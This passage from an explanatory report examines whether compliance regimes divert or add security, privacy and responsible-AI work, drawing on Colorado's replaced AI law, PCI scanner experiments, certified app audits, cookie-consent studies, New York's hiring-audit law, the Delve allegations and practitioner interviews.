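That law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law focuses on transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

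Colorado's replacement AI law removes the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Critics had said the original duties would hold back innovation. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements.

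Some companies probably started building programmes based on NIST's framework to prepare for Colorado's original law before it was repealed. Researchers could study what these companies do with the programmes and their staff now that Colorado offers no legal credit, which could help show whether the law diverted effort from other work or increased the total.

### Can a NIST framework serve as a legal standard?

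Choi argues that legislators expect too much of NIST. Its voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity, software development and AI avoid concrete measurements and required outcomes, so two companies with very different practices can both follow them. Choi calls these documents "un-standards" because they don't make practice more uniform, as a conventional standard does.

Choi supports this with NIST's history. In 1965 Congress told the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. In the first decade it spent nearly four-fifths of the relevant budget on this work but published only 27 standards, many on simple matters such as punch cards and magnetic tape. A new standard took about three years to develop internally and five with an outside group. The agency issued another 97 in the next decade but has since withdrawn nearly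 all the standards in the series.

Choi argues that NIST gave up on uniform standards because software practice varies too much, and that legislators should learn from its experience. There may be no single standard of reasonable care for software. A law that refers to a NIST framework largely accepts that companies will govern themselves, even though it may look as if it sets such a standard.

Other legal scholars are more optimistic. William McGeveran argued in 2019 that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and independent industry standards coexist without conflict because experts broadly agree on the core of a company's duty to protect data. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis found in 2023 that state definitions of reasonable security were converging on a combination of NIST's framework and a list of controls from the Center for Internet Security. If so, courts could use the frameworks as a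 shared list of topics and ask experts whether a company did enough on each.

This answers part of Choi's objection, because a framework doesn't have to settle every case to be useful in court. But agreement on the topics doesn't show how much protection is enough. Charlotte Tschider, another legal scholar, thinks the frameworks' flexibility makes it very difficult for courts to decide whether a company's practices were reasonable. With the Detroit laptop, a court could use a framework to identify encryption and access control as relevant, but it would still have to decide how much the hospital should have done to stop a nurse from keeping the password with the computer.

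## Tests of certified and regulated systems

An online shop with a security certificate can still leak its customers' card numbers. This may happen because the standard has no clause that covers the weakness, because the auditor misses a violation, or because the shop ignores a clause, perhaps since nobody checks.

A failure bears directly on whether mapping misdirects work only when the clause misses the risk, because a team can then follow its crosswalk faithfully and still leave customers exposed. If the auditor or the shop is at fault, the work the clause requires would have helped if someone had done it.

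News of a breach rarely makes clear which of these happened. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) avoided this problem in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by building a shop and planting its flaws themselves.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

The payment card standard, PCI DSS, requires on-site audits only for large merchants, usually those with more than six million card transactions a year and sometimes those with more than one million. Most online shops fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website every three months.

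The researchers started from OpenCart, free software that merchants use, and added 35 flaws based on the standard. The shop had a working basket and checkout but a dummy payment system. They put it online only for the scans, so that no real customer would enter a card number.

A remote scan can detect roughly what a curious visitor could, such as a database that accepts connections from the internet or an expired security certificate. It can't show what the shop has stored in the database.

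| Part of the shop | Planted flaws | Example | Visible to a remote scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 14 | Anyone on the internet can reach the database | Yes |
| Server software | 7 | The shop runs a version with known weaknesses | Yes |
| Web pages | 8 | Text typed into the login form can run as a database command | Yes, with effort |
| Stored data | 6 | The shop keeps the security codes from customers' cards | No |

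The shop had 29 visible flaws, and the industry's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of them before it can pass a scan. The researchers ordered a scan with every flaw in place, fixed only what the scanning company told them to fix, and ordered another scan. When the shop passed, they counted the remaining flaws.

The paper tested six scanning services, two of them on free trials. The card industry's council had approved four, and the other two sold card-industry scans without its approval. The paper doesn't name the services because their terms forbade publishing such comparisons.

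| Price of the scan | Approved? | Visible flaws found | Flaws left when certified | Flaws found but waved through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two companies, one scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six certified a server that still had major vulnerabilities. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption, which should have meant automatic failure.

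The scanners missed some flaws despite attempting to find them. The best scanner found two of the eight flaws in the web pages and the others found none, although the shop's logs show that each scan sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners on the flaws that the card scanners had missed, and these did little better. One found the unencrypted logins, another found one of the two login forms that ran database commands, and the two commercial products found nothing.

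The flaws in the last column of the table are harder to excuse. The rules treat a database open to the internet as an automatic failure. All six services found the shop's open database, but only two required the shop to close it. A shop chooses and pays its own scanner, so a strict scanner may lose business to a lenient one. The card industry's council can counter this pressure because it decides which scanners are approved. It told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers, but a shop has little reason to complain about a lenient scan.

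These results are about auditors who miss or excuse breaches of a clause. The shop that Rahaman and colleagues used contained only flaws the standard already covered. The study covered only six scanners, two of which shared a system, and that is too few to estimate a failure rate for the industry.

But a team that wants to pass works towards the scan, not the full text of the standard. The longest of the industry's questionnaires has 340 questions, and the researchers judged that a scanner could check the answers to 31 of them. Most of the rest concern company policies and what the software can do, and for those the bank largely has to trust the merchant. Because the scan checks a shop's certificate but can't check how it stores card numbers, a shop with one free week might renew the certificate and put off encrypting the numbers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the scan is the measure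 and storage is the unmeasured task, even though the standard has clauses on both. This is a prediction, since the study didn't look at how shops spent their time.

The researchers themselves had to rewrite working code to get the certificate. The best scanner had reported a database weakness that didn't exist, because the shop's currency menu repeated the scanner's test text back to it.

### 1,203 real shops

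The researchers then checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They used 17 of their tests, leaving out any that might disrupt a working shop. In May 2019, 94% of the sites had at least one violation, 86% had at least one that should have disqualified them, and 43% had two or more such violations.

The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading code from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. Criminals can use such code to copy card numbers as customers type them, but they first have to tamper with it. Flaws that were easier to exploit were less common. About 14% of sites let visitors send sensitive information without encryption, 9% ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program, and 5% left a database port open. No site had a database with the default password. The 86% figure therefore includes sites with very different levels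 of risk, many of which would not have been easy to break into.

Popular sites did somewhat better. Of the shops drawn from the 500 most visited sites on the researchers' list, 82% had disqualifying flaws, compared with 95% of those from the bottom 500. About a quarter of the less popular group had an open database port, while none of the popular group did.

Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, since banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it. A flawed site might have been scanned carelessly, changed its software after the last scan, or never sent its bank a report. The survey can't distinguish auditors who miss violations from shops that ignore the clause, but it does show that the written clauses were a poor guide to what shops ran.

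### Target

The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. In November, attackers got into its network and then stole the details of 40 million payment cards. A company of Target's size needs an on-site audit, unlike a small online shop, so a weak remote scan can't be the whole explanation.

Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the attack in a 2014 report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*. The attackers entered Target's network with a login stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, moved to more sensitive parts of the network, and installed software that copied card data from the tills. Target's security system raised alarms, but the company appears not to have acted on them.

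The Target case fits more than one of the three failures, although people cite it as proof that compliance isn't security. PCI DSS didn't require companies to separate their card systems from the rest of their networks, so the standard may not have covered the risk. It did require companies to monitor their systems, so Target may not have followed a clause that would have helped. The assessor may also have overlooked something, or the network may have changed in the two months after the assessor's visit.

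### Certified apps that break no clause

Better evidence of clauses that miss a risk comes from apps that control home cameras, locks and other devices. In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues analyzed eleven such apps, all certified by ioXt, an alliance with its own security standard. They looked for ten common encryption mistakes and found 35 flaws in nine of the apps.

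Several of these mistakes were basic. Three apps contained code that accepts any security certificate, so an attacker on the same network could pose as the company's server. In one of them, this code handled account creation and login, so an attacker could take over the account and every device attached to it. Four apps used an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, which reveals patterns in the data. Some software uses this mode by default, so a programmer can make this mistake by accident.

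At least one case looks deliberate. An app from Tuya, whose tools more than 580,000 developers use, built the name of the weak mode by altering letters in the name of a stronger one. Anyone skimming the code would see the stronger name. Mandal and colleagues think the developer did this to get past checks, though their only evidence was the code.

They then tried to show that the flawed apps broke the ioXt standard or any of four other standards and guidelines, but couldn't. Some criteria sounded strict, but the flawed code could pass under a literal reading. Some tests used vague terms that left the decision to the tester. Some essential requirements in the ioXt standard applied only "where possible".

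An engineer at one of these companies who wants a week to replace the weak mode therefore has to request time for work that isn't mapped to any clause. Under a stricter clause, the certification budget would have covered that week.

The researchers also examined eleven comparable uncertified apps and found 22 flaws in eight of them. The certified apps did no better on these mistakes, and on a simple count they did worse. If certification had made developers work much harder on this part of security, we would expect the certified apps to have fewer flaws. But eleven apps are too few to show that certification did harm, and the developers may have improved things that the researchers didn't test.

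The certificates didn't lead to later repairs either. Six of the nine flawed apps were at least as vulnerable in their latest versions. The maker of one app told the researchers it had fixed the problem, but they found it had only rearranged the surrounding code.

### Consent banners that ignore the answer

European privacy law has a fairly clear rule on consent, and outsiders can test whether firms obey it. A website needs a visitor's consent before it stores tracking cookies, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires that consent to be freely given and unambiguous. Websites responded by adding consent banners.

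Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked popular websites in every EU country as the GDPR was introduced. The share with a consent notice rose from about 46% in January 2018 to about 62% just after the law took effect, which would be a success if measured by the number of controls in place.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British sites that used a consent banner from one of the five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: visitors had to give consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. Half of the sites had no button to refuse everything.

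These choices matter to the firms because they affect how many visitors consent. In an experiment with 40 people, the same researchers found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A web team may therefore spend a month on a banner that is mapped to a legal clause and still leave visitors with less choice than a plainer design would have given them.

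It takes more work to measure what happens after a visitor refuses. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) examined the consent signal that a banner stores and passes to advertisers. Of 1,426 European sites that used the advertising industry's shared consent system, 141 recorded consent before the visitor made a choice. In closer tests of 560 sites, 27 recorded consent even after the visitor refused.

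That is only about 5%, but a correct record of a refusal doesn't mean that the tracking stops. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) checked what sites did with cookies, using a set of 97,000 sites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably went on collecting data from visitors who had refused. This figure is uncertain because a program had to infer each cookie's purpose and can get some of them wrong. The sites also differ from those in the 2020 study, so the two figures don't show a trend. Even so, the gap between them is a reason not to accept a stored record as evidence that a control works.

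In most of these cases the firm ignores the clause. The law already requires a real choice, and a team that mapped its work to that requirement and met it would have built a better banner. Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance fits well, since users can see the banner but not the cookies. The studies offer little evidence that the clause itself drew attention away from a greater privacy risk, though they weren't designed to test this.

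### A hiring law with a formula

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is one of the few AI laws that use calculations to assess fairness. It applies to employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

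The audit centres on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool screens 350 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

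The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so the audit can detect a tool that treats Black women badly while treating Black men and white women well. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so an automated video interview that gives low scores to people with a stammer could still have perfect ratios.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can tell a good candidate from a bad one. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. So would one that picked the best-qualified men and a random selection of women, as long as it picked the same share of each.

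If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

In these cases the clause misses the risk, and it's easy to see how that could affect a team's choices. A company that sells hiring software could spend a month bringing its ratios closer to 1, or it could spend that month testing whether its scores predict job performance or how the tool treats disabled applicants. Customers in New York will ask for the ratios. But published audits don't show how vendors divided their time, and some vendors may not have tested for bias at all before the law gave them a reason to.

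Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has no such tool, or has lawyers who concluded that a recruiter makes the real decision.

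An employer with a bad ratio has a particular reason to reach that conclusion, because the published figure could end up in a discrimination lawsuit, while a first violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $500.

Officials did little to settle the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know what software rejected them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

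Local Law 144 therefore has weak enforcement as well as a narrow formula. This limits its value as evidence about diversion, because employers have little reason to move effort towards the clauses of a law they can safely ignore.

### The Delve allegations

In a more extreme case, a company could be certified without doing any of the mapped work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing audits, of arranging this for hundreds of customers. Delve denies the accusation.

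The company was valued at $300 million and promised to use AI to make customers compliant in days. Much of its business involved SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls. A "Type II" report covers whether those controls worked over a period of months, so the accountant has to test each one and record the result.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) wrote as an employee of one of the customers. The main evidence was a spreadsheet, publicly accessible in December 2025, that linked to customers' audit reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software, and nearly all shared the same grammatical mistakes. Some reports contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its company.

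DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports in the analysis gave identical conclusions, including the same missing word in a sentence stating that the customer had had no security incidents. Every report also stated that no key staff had changed roles and that the customer had lost no clients of its own during the period.

The writer also described using the software, which offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a list of ten standard risks, and a public page of security measures that went live before the customer had done any work. The writer's own company knew that its new policies were inaccurate and adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. If this account is accurate, the customer ignored the clauses, the auditor failed to notice, and the software made both easier.

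Delve replied that it doesn't produce fake evidence, that its templates come from auditors, and that customers can choose their own audit firm. It said overlap between reports is normal because many companies adopt the same controls. It later added that independent firms issue the reports.

Shared templates could well explain identical lists of controls, and even identical grammatical mistakes. They explain identical test results less well, since 259 companies are unlikely to have all gone months without a change in key staff. However, Delve's chief executive told customers that the leaked links led to drafts, and final reports can differ from drafts. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from a security advisory firm, repeats the main figures, but they come from the anonymous writer's analysis.

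Delve then changed some of its practices without accepting the accusations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company had grown too fast to meet its own standards. He offered free new audits and penetration tests, and announced that Delve was dropping some audit firms and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. The statement also accused an attacker of buying Delve's product under false pretences, stealing its data and running a smear campaign with cherry-picked screenshots.

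The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of the founders described this as "parting ways". Inc. reported that several customers, including the software company Lovable, had announced that they were moving to rival platforms.

If the allegations are true, they are evidence against certificates but only weak evidence that mapping misdirects work, because accepting invented board minutes takes a few seconds and leaves engineers free for other tasks. DeepDelver put the time required at about two hours per employee, plus an unstated number of hours collecting screenshots.

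The larger cost came later, when the writer's company lost several deals. Some potential clients never opened the report, but others asked to see the penetration test and risk assessment behind it. The company had neither in a form it could defend, and the deals fell through while it rushed to do the work properly.

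## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Most security teams report building more than what maps to a clause. For *Above and Beyond*, Stevens and colleagues surveyed 40 American security professionals who worked with compliance standards, and 37 said their organisations had added measures that they believed no standard required. Only ten thought compliance protected their organisation well enough against most threats, while 23 thought it didn't and seven were unsure. Seven of those ten also said their organisations had added measures.

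### What security teams add

Respondents chose from a list of 18 measures and could name others. These were the most common:

| Measure | Respondents (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | 32 |
| Endpoint detection and response (software that watches computers for suspicious activity) | 26 |
| Regular reviews of who can use which accounts | 21 |
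| Threat hunting (searching for intruders who are already inside) | 20 |
| Threat intelligence (news feeds about current attacks) | 19 |
| Hands-on security training | 19 |
| A board that approves changes to systems | 18 |
| Threat modelling (working out likely attacks in advance) | 16 |

Some of these measures may be mapped work after all. The researchers checked many of them against the standards respondents named and found that nearly all went beyond the text. They couldn't check every one because some standards were private and others vague. One of their examples is multi-factor authentication, the most popular measure. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which 33 respondents used, calls for authentication in proportion to the risk and mentions both single-factor and multi-factor methods. An organisation that adds a second factor might be exceeding that clause or only meeting it.

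A bigger limitation is that respondents reported which measures they had added but not how much time these took. In the numerical example from the theory section, the team that cared about auditors' praise still put 20 of its 100 units of effort into unmapped work, and its members could truthfully have ticked several boxes on this list. The survey therefore refutes the claim that teams build only what maps to a clause, but it doesn't show whether they would have built much more without the audits.

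### Why they add it

The researchers hadn't asked about breaches, but 21 respondents gave past incidents as a reason for adding measures. One described a public data breach followed by "immediate pressure to prove" to management that the team was acting. The new measures sometimes had little to do with the incident. Three respondents indicated that adding a measure, even an unrelated one, showed the rest of the organisation that the security team was putting money and people into the problem.

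Twenty respondents said budgets were a key factor, and five of them wanted any extra measure to save time and money. Sixteen relied heavily on outside experts or marketing. Five complained that executives chose measures without asking technical staff, and one blamed the "whim" of the chief information officer. In other organisations, eight managers had adopted a total of 26 measures that their technical staff suggested.

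So a team that does work the clauses don't require doesn't necessarily address the largest risk. It may buy what a salesperson recommended after the last breach. One respondent said executives often used threat intelligence to claim they were doing something. That sounds much like symbolic compliance, except that no clause required it. Judging whether a clause displaced better work requires comparing the work it led to with what the organisation would otherwise have chosen, which isn't always what its best engineer would have chosen.

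Thirty respondents said the added measures had been valuable. At one organisation, threat hunting, live exercises and a programme for outsiders to report flaws had revealed "numerous gaps" that the required annual tests missed. This is good evidence that unmapped work can find problems that mapped work misses. But another organisation had paid a six-figure sum for intrusion detection systems that stayed in storage, and eleven respondents described measures that did little good because they were poorly managed.

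Respondents were happiest with defences that need little human attention, such as multi-factor authentication, which they rated 4.35 out of 5 on average. They were significantly less satisfied with training, human reviews and measures that need constant work, such as threat hunting. These satisfaction ratings don't show which measures stopped the most attacks, and a control that causes no trouble may get a high score even if nobody has tested it.

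The result of 37 out of 40 is a poor estimate of how many American organisations do the same, because the sample is small and probably favourable. Stevens and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and referrals, and kept 40 of 100 responses after removing people who weren't qualified or didn't finish. Their invitations explained the purpose of the study, which would attract people with something to say about going beyond compliance. The 40 had worked in the field for an average of 15 years, and more than half were managers.

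The only respondent who worked in finance considered compliance sufficient "because there are SO many" standards, which suggests that standards may cover nearly all useful security work in a heavily regulated industry.

### Two accounts of privacy work

Interview studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether legal duties help or hinder people who work on privacy. The law and information scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that some privacy officers had considerable influence over their companies. Ari Waldman found that this influence had barely reached some engineers.

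Bamberger and Mulligan published their first results in 2011 and a book in 2015. Waldman describes their core group as nine leading privacy professionals at multinational corporations. The wider project compared the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. For *Privacy in Europe* (2013), they used interviews and questionnaires. Mulligan mentions "scores of interviews" in *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, posted by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff. They spoke to privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators.

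Although American privacy law is patchy, Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers in the US and Germany had more room to innovate than those in the other three countries they studied. They attribute this to open-ended duties combined with an active regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices without first giving them a list of steps to follow. Companies therefore need someone who can judge what customers would object to, and the threat of an investigation gives executives a reason to listen to that person. If the law instead specifies each form and filing, a company can give the job to someone who only handles paperwork.

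Like Coglianese and Lazer's planning rules, an open-ended duty lets a privacy officer claim credit for almost any project that might prevent a scandal.

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) examined whether the officers' ideas reached the people who write the code. Waldman interviewed engineers and lawyers at American technology companies, from start-ups to market leaders, and observed product development. The interviews were under way by October 2016, and the article presents the results as preliminary.

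Many of the engineers thought privacy meant giving users notice of what happens to their data, and much of American law treats it the same way. Many others equated privacy with encryption. Few could remember a one-to-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work.

For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman also interviewed privacy professionals and executives who sell compliance software, and studied product demonstrations, webinars and trade literature. The article describes a compliance market in which paperwork and avoiding legal risk take priority over protecting consumers. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* extends the argument with nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, the book examines why privacy outcomes are poor at firms whose privacy staff are well trained and well meaning.

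Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked. A respected privacy officer can have influence with the chief executive while an engineer at the same company has never met anyone from the privacy team. Waldman accepts Bamberger and Mulligan's account of the officers but argues that the officers' ideas haven't spread. The researchers also agree about regulators. In Waldman's interviews, companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their products.

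Bamberger and Mulligan think vague law can strengthen a privacy officer, while Waldman thinks it lets companies define compliance to suit themselves. Waldman also sees little advantage in clearer rules that cover only process, because software can generate the paper trail. Vague law could have either effect, depending on whether the regulator examines products or paperwork. But Waldman doesn't think better conditions would be enough, and told the privacy blog TeachPrivacy in an interview that internal privacy governance is itself flawed because companies co-opt the people who do it.

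People disagree about whether the paperwork has any effect. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes Waldman calling impact assessments, audits and training "window dressing", and a critic who calls it "a false conclusion" that assessments don't work. Settling this would require following a set of assessments to see which ones changed a product.

Waldman's evidence fits symbolic compliance better than diversion, because engineers who never meet the privacy team can't be losing many hours to its paperwork. If Waldman is right, the harm is that a company with complete paperwork has less reason to ask more of its engineers. The engineers who equated privacy with encryption come closer to diversion, since Waldman reports that security priorities crowded out concern for consumers. That resembles Miller and Tucker's guess about hospitals, although here the pressure came from companies' own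 security goals and not clearly from a legal clause.

### The law as an argument for money

The most direct accounts of added effort come from interviews about AI. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams lacked staff, time and money, and managers resisted work that would delay a launch.

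Practitioners described regulation as one of their best arguments to managers. They said the work was a condition of operating in a regulated market and no longer an optional ethical project. This argument was most effective at companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments, where managers were used to acting on such warnings. Practitioners cited privacy law, sector rules in finance and healthcare, and the then forthcoming EU AI Act.

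Deng and colleagues cite only six studies when they mainly state this finding, compared with the 120 or more that describe the shortage. An argument that practitioners find persuasive also doesn't always produce a budget. Still, the security survey is consistent with the finding. Two of Stevens and colleagues' respondents had to justify unmapped measures to senior managers by their return on investment, which they wouldn't have to do if a clause required the measures. Another respondent thought compliance failed against "nearly all threats" and dismissed it as a self-protective effort "to make leaders invest in security". Although the respondent meant this as a complaint, a security team might welcome the investment.

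The law can also bring people into a project. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them about whom they consult when they build a system. Only 28% named legal requirements as a reason for consulting anyone, but those who did ranked it second among their reasons. In one example of mapped work, an interviewee's team had brought in outside specialists to give "their professional OK" because it didn't want to break the law.

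### Time spent on evidence

The best testimony for diversion comes from people who have to prove what they did. Wang and Groth interviewed fourteen practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025 for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026). Ten worked with data or models, and four were legal and compliance staff in the audit industry.

A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. The study's title comes from the data scientist's description of reconstructing, after the fact, why a model uses certain data. One engineer's team waited until something went wrong to diagram where its data came from. One of the compliance staff said some teams assumed they could do what they liked after lawyers approved a design, until the next major review.

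This data scientist's main job was to validate models for compliance. If the bank created that job because of its regulators, the weeks of report-writing were added effort rather than time lost from other work. Recording the source of each field during the work could also make faulty predictions easier to trace.

The interviewees who complained about this work mostly wanted better mapping. They asked for templates, checklists and tools that record the legal reason for using each piece of data alongside the technical details. Several teams had already built their own checking tools because commercial ones didn't cover what compliance required, though interviewees thought smaller companies would struggle to afford to build their own.

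Financial incentives can strengthen the pull towards evidence. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed fifteen people in AI-related roles in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Participants expected companies to do the bare minimum to comply with the law. Staff bonuses often depended on company objectives such as certification, which gave employees a reason to do only enough to pass, or even to lie. External auditors sometimes discussed their findings with a company before writing the official report.

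This is very close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because people get a bonus for the certificate but none for the quality of the work behind it. But the evidence is thin. McCormack and colleagues don't report how many participants mentioned bonuses, and only two of the fifteen raised financial pressure on auditors. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and none of the participants was a machine-learning engineer.

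Bare-minimum compliance is also ambiguous evidence of diversion. A team that does as little mapped work as possible has more time for everything else, and might use it to investigate a worrying failure. The interviews suggest that it would more often return to product work. Participants described compliance as an administrative task that distracted them from their department's main goals, which usually weren't about safety.

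Deng and colleagues found a similar reward at some companies, which had made documentation part of employees' performance targets. Earlier studies had described documentation as voluntary work that often went undone. A target can correct that neglect but can also lead people to write documents that nobody reads. Practitioners in the review reported better records but also feared that record-keeping was becoming an exercise in compliance.

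The law may influence priorities without any bonus. Privacy came first in each of four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the goals of responsible AI, and Deng and colleagues connect this to existing privacy law. But one of those surveys also included members of the public, who tended to put safety and privacy ahead of other goals, so practitioners may have ranked privacy first for the same reasons as the public.

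### Neglect that no clause caused

Much of the testimony describes safety work being set aside for reasons other than compliance. When an engineer in Wang and Groth's study wanted to fix a model that performed badly for some groups, the business wanted to keep it live, and the fix became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that leaders in finance and insurance choose between versions of a model mainly by profit, even when staff have pointed out bias. These companies would not have had more time for fairness work even if they had mapped no legal clauses to technical controls.

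Kallina and colleagues found the same pressure in decisions about whom to consult. About a third of their respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Practitioners were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press. The researchers conclude that legal pressure could lead companies to consult more groups, since they already consult the people whom customers and lawyers care about. If so, a new clause would draw effort towards neglected work.

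Many practitioners also lack the skills the work requires. More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review report gaps in training or expertise. In one of them, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked results to argue that their model was fair. They would have had plenty of numbers to enter in a crosswalk, but more time wouldn't have done much to help them understand those numbers.

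Some companies in regulated industries such as finance, recruitment and healthcare had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it. This looks like symbolic compliance, and it requires almost no work from engineers. Other practitioners in the review worried that their work was turning into box-ticking, and they mostly blamed a lack of time and staff. A company that gives one person one week to assess a model will probably get a checklist, whatever the law requires.

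Even extra security work can follow this pattern. One of Stevens and colleagues' respondents worked for an organisation whose compliance programmes didn't require an up-to-date map of its network, and it had none. It then paid threat hunters to search a network that its own administrators didn't understand. No clause required either the map or the hunt, and the organisation chose the exciting task over the dull but useful one. The clauses contributed to this only by leaving out the map.

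### What people can't know about their own work

Engineers can report how they spent their time, but they can only guess how they would have spent it without the law. The bank's data scientist knows that the report took weeks. To say that the law diverted those weeks from other work, the data scientist would also have to know whether the bank would have kept the job without the law, and what work it would have assigned instead.

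Two people can also honestly describe the same change in opposite ways. In the numerical example, where audits bring a bigger budget but also shift work towards the clauses, a manager would report that the law had added effort, and an engineer would report that unaudited work had fallen by more than half. Both would be right, but neither could see from their own position that total risk reduction had risen slightly. Researchers who interview mostly managers will therefore tend to hear about added effort, while those who interview mostly engineers will tend to hear about work being diverted. This may partly explain why Bamberger and Mulligan differ from Waldman.

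People probably remember the burdens of compliance more readily than its benefits. They remember a month of collecting screenshots, but someone hired because of a clause may never learn why the post existed. Fear of consequences has the opposite effect, since few employees want to tell a stranger that their company cheats. Wang and Groth tried to get around this by asking about hypothetical cases. One engineer, asked about a promising dataset of unclear origin, admitted they might try it "just to see if it helps". That answer is unusually frank, but it is a prediction about an imaginary dataset, and the researchers had no access to company systems to check it against what teams do.

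Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work (contextual inquiry) and only two ran controlled experiments. In one of the better designs, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They reported that the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Repeating the interviews reduces errors from faulty memory, but it can't separate the effect of new laws from that of other changes in AI over those three years.

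Most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A bank's experience with a credit model may not apply to a lab that tests whether its newest system can help build a weapon.

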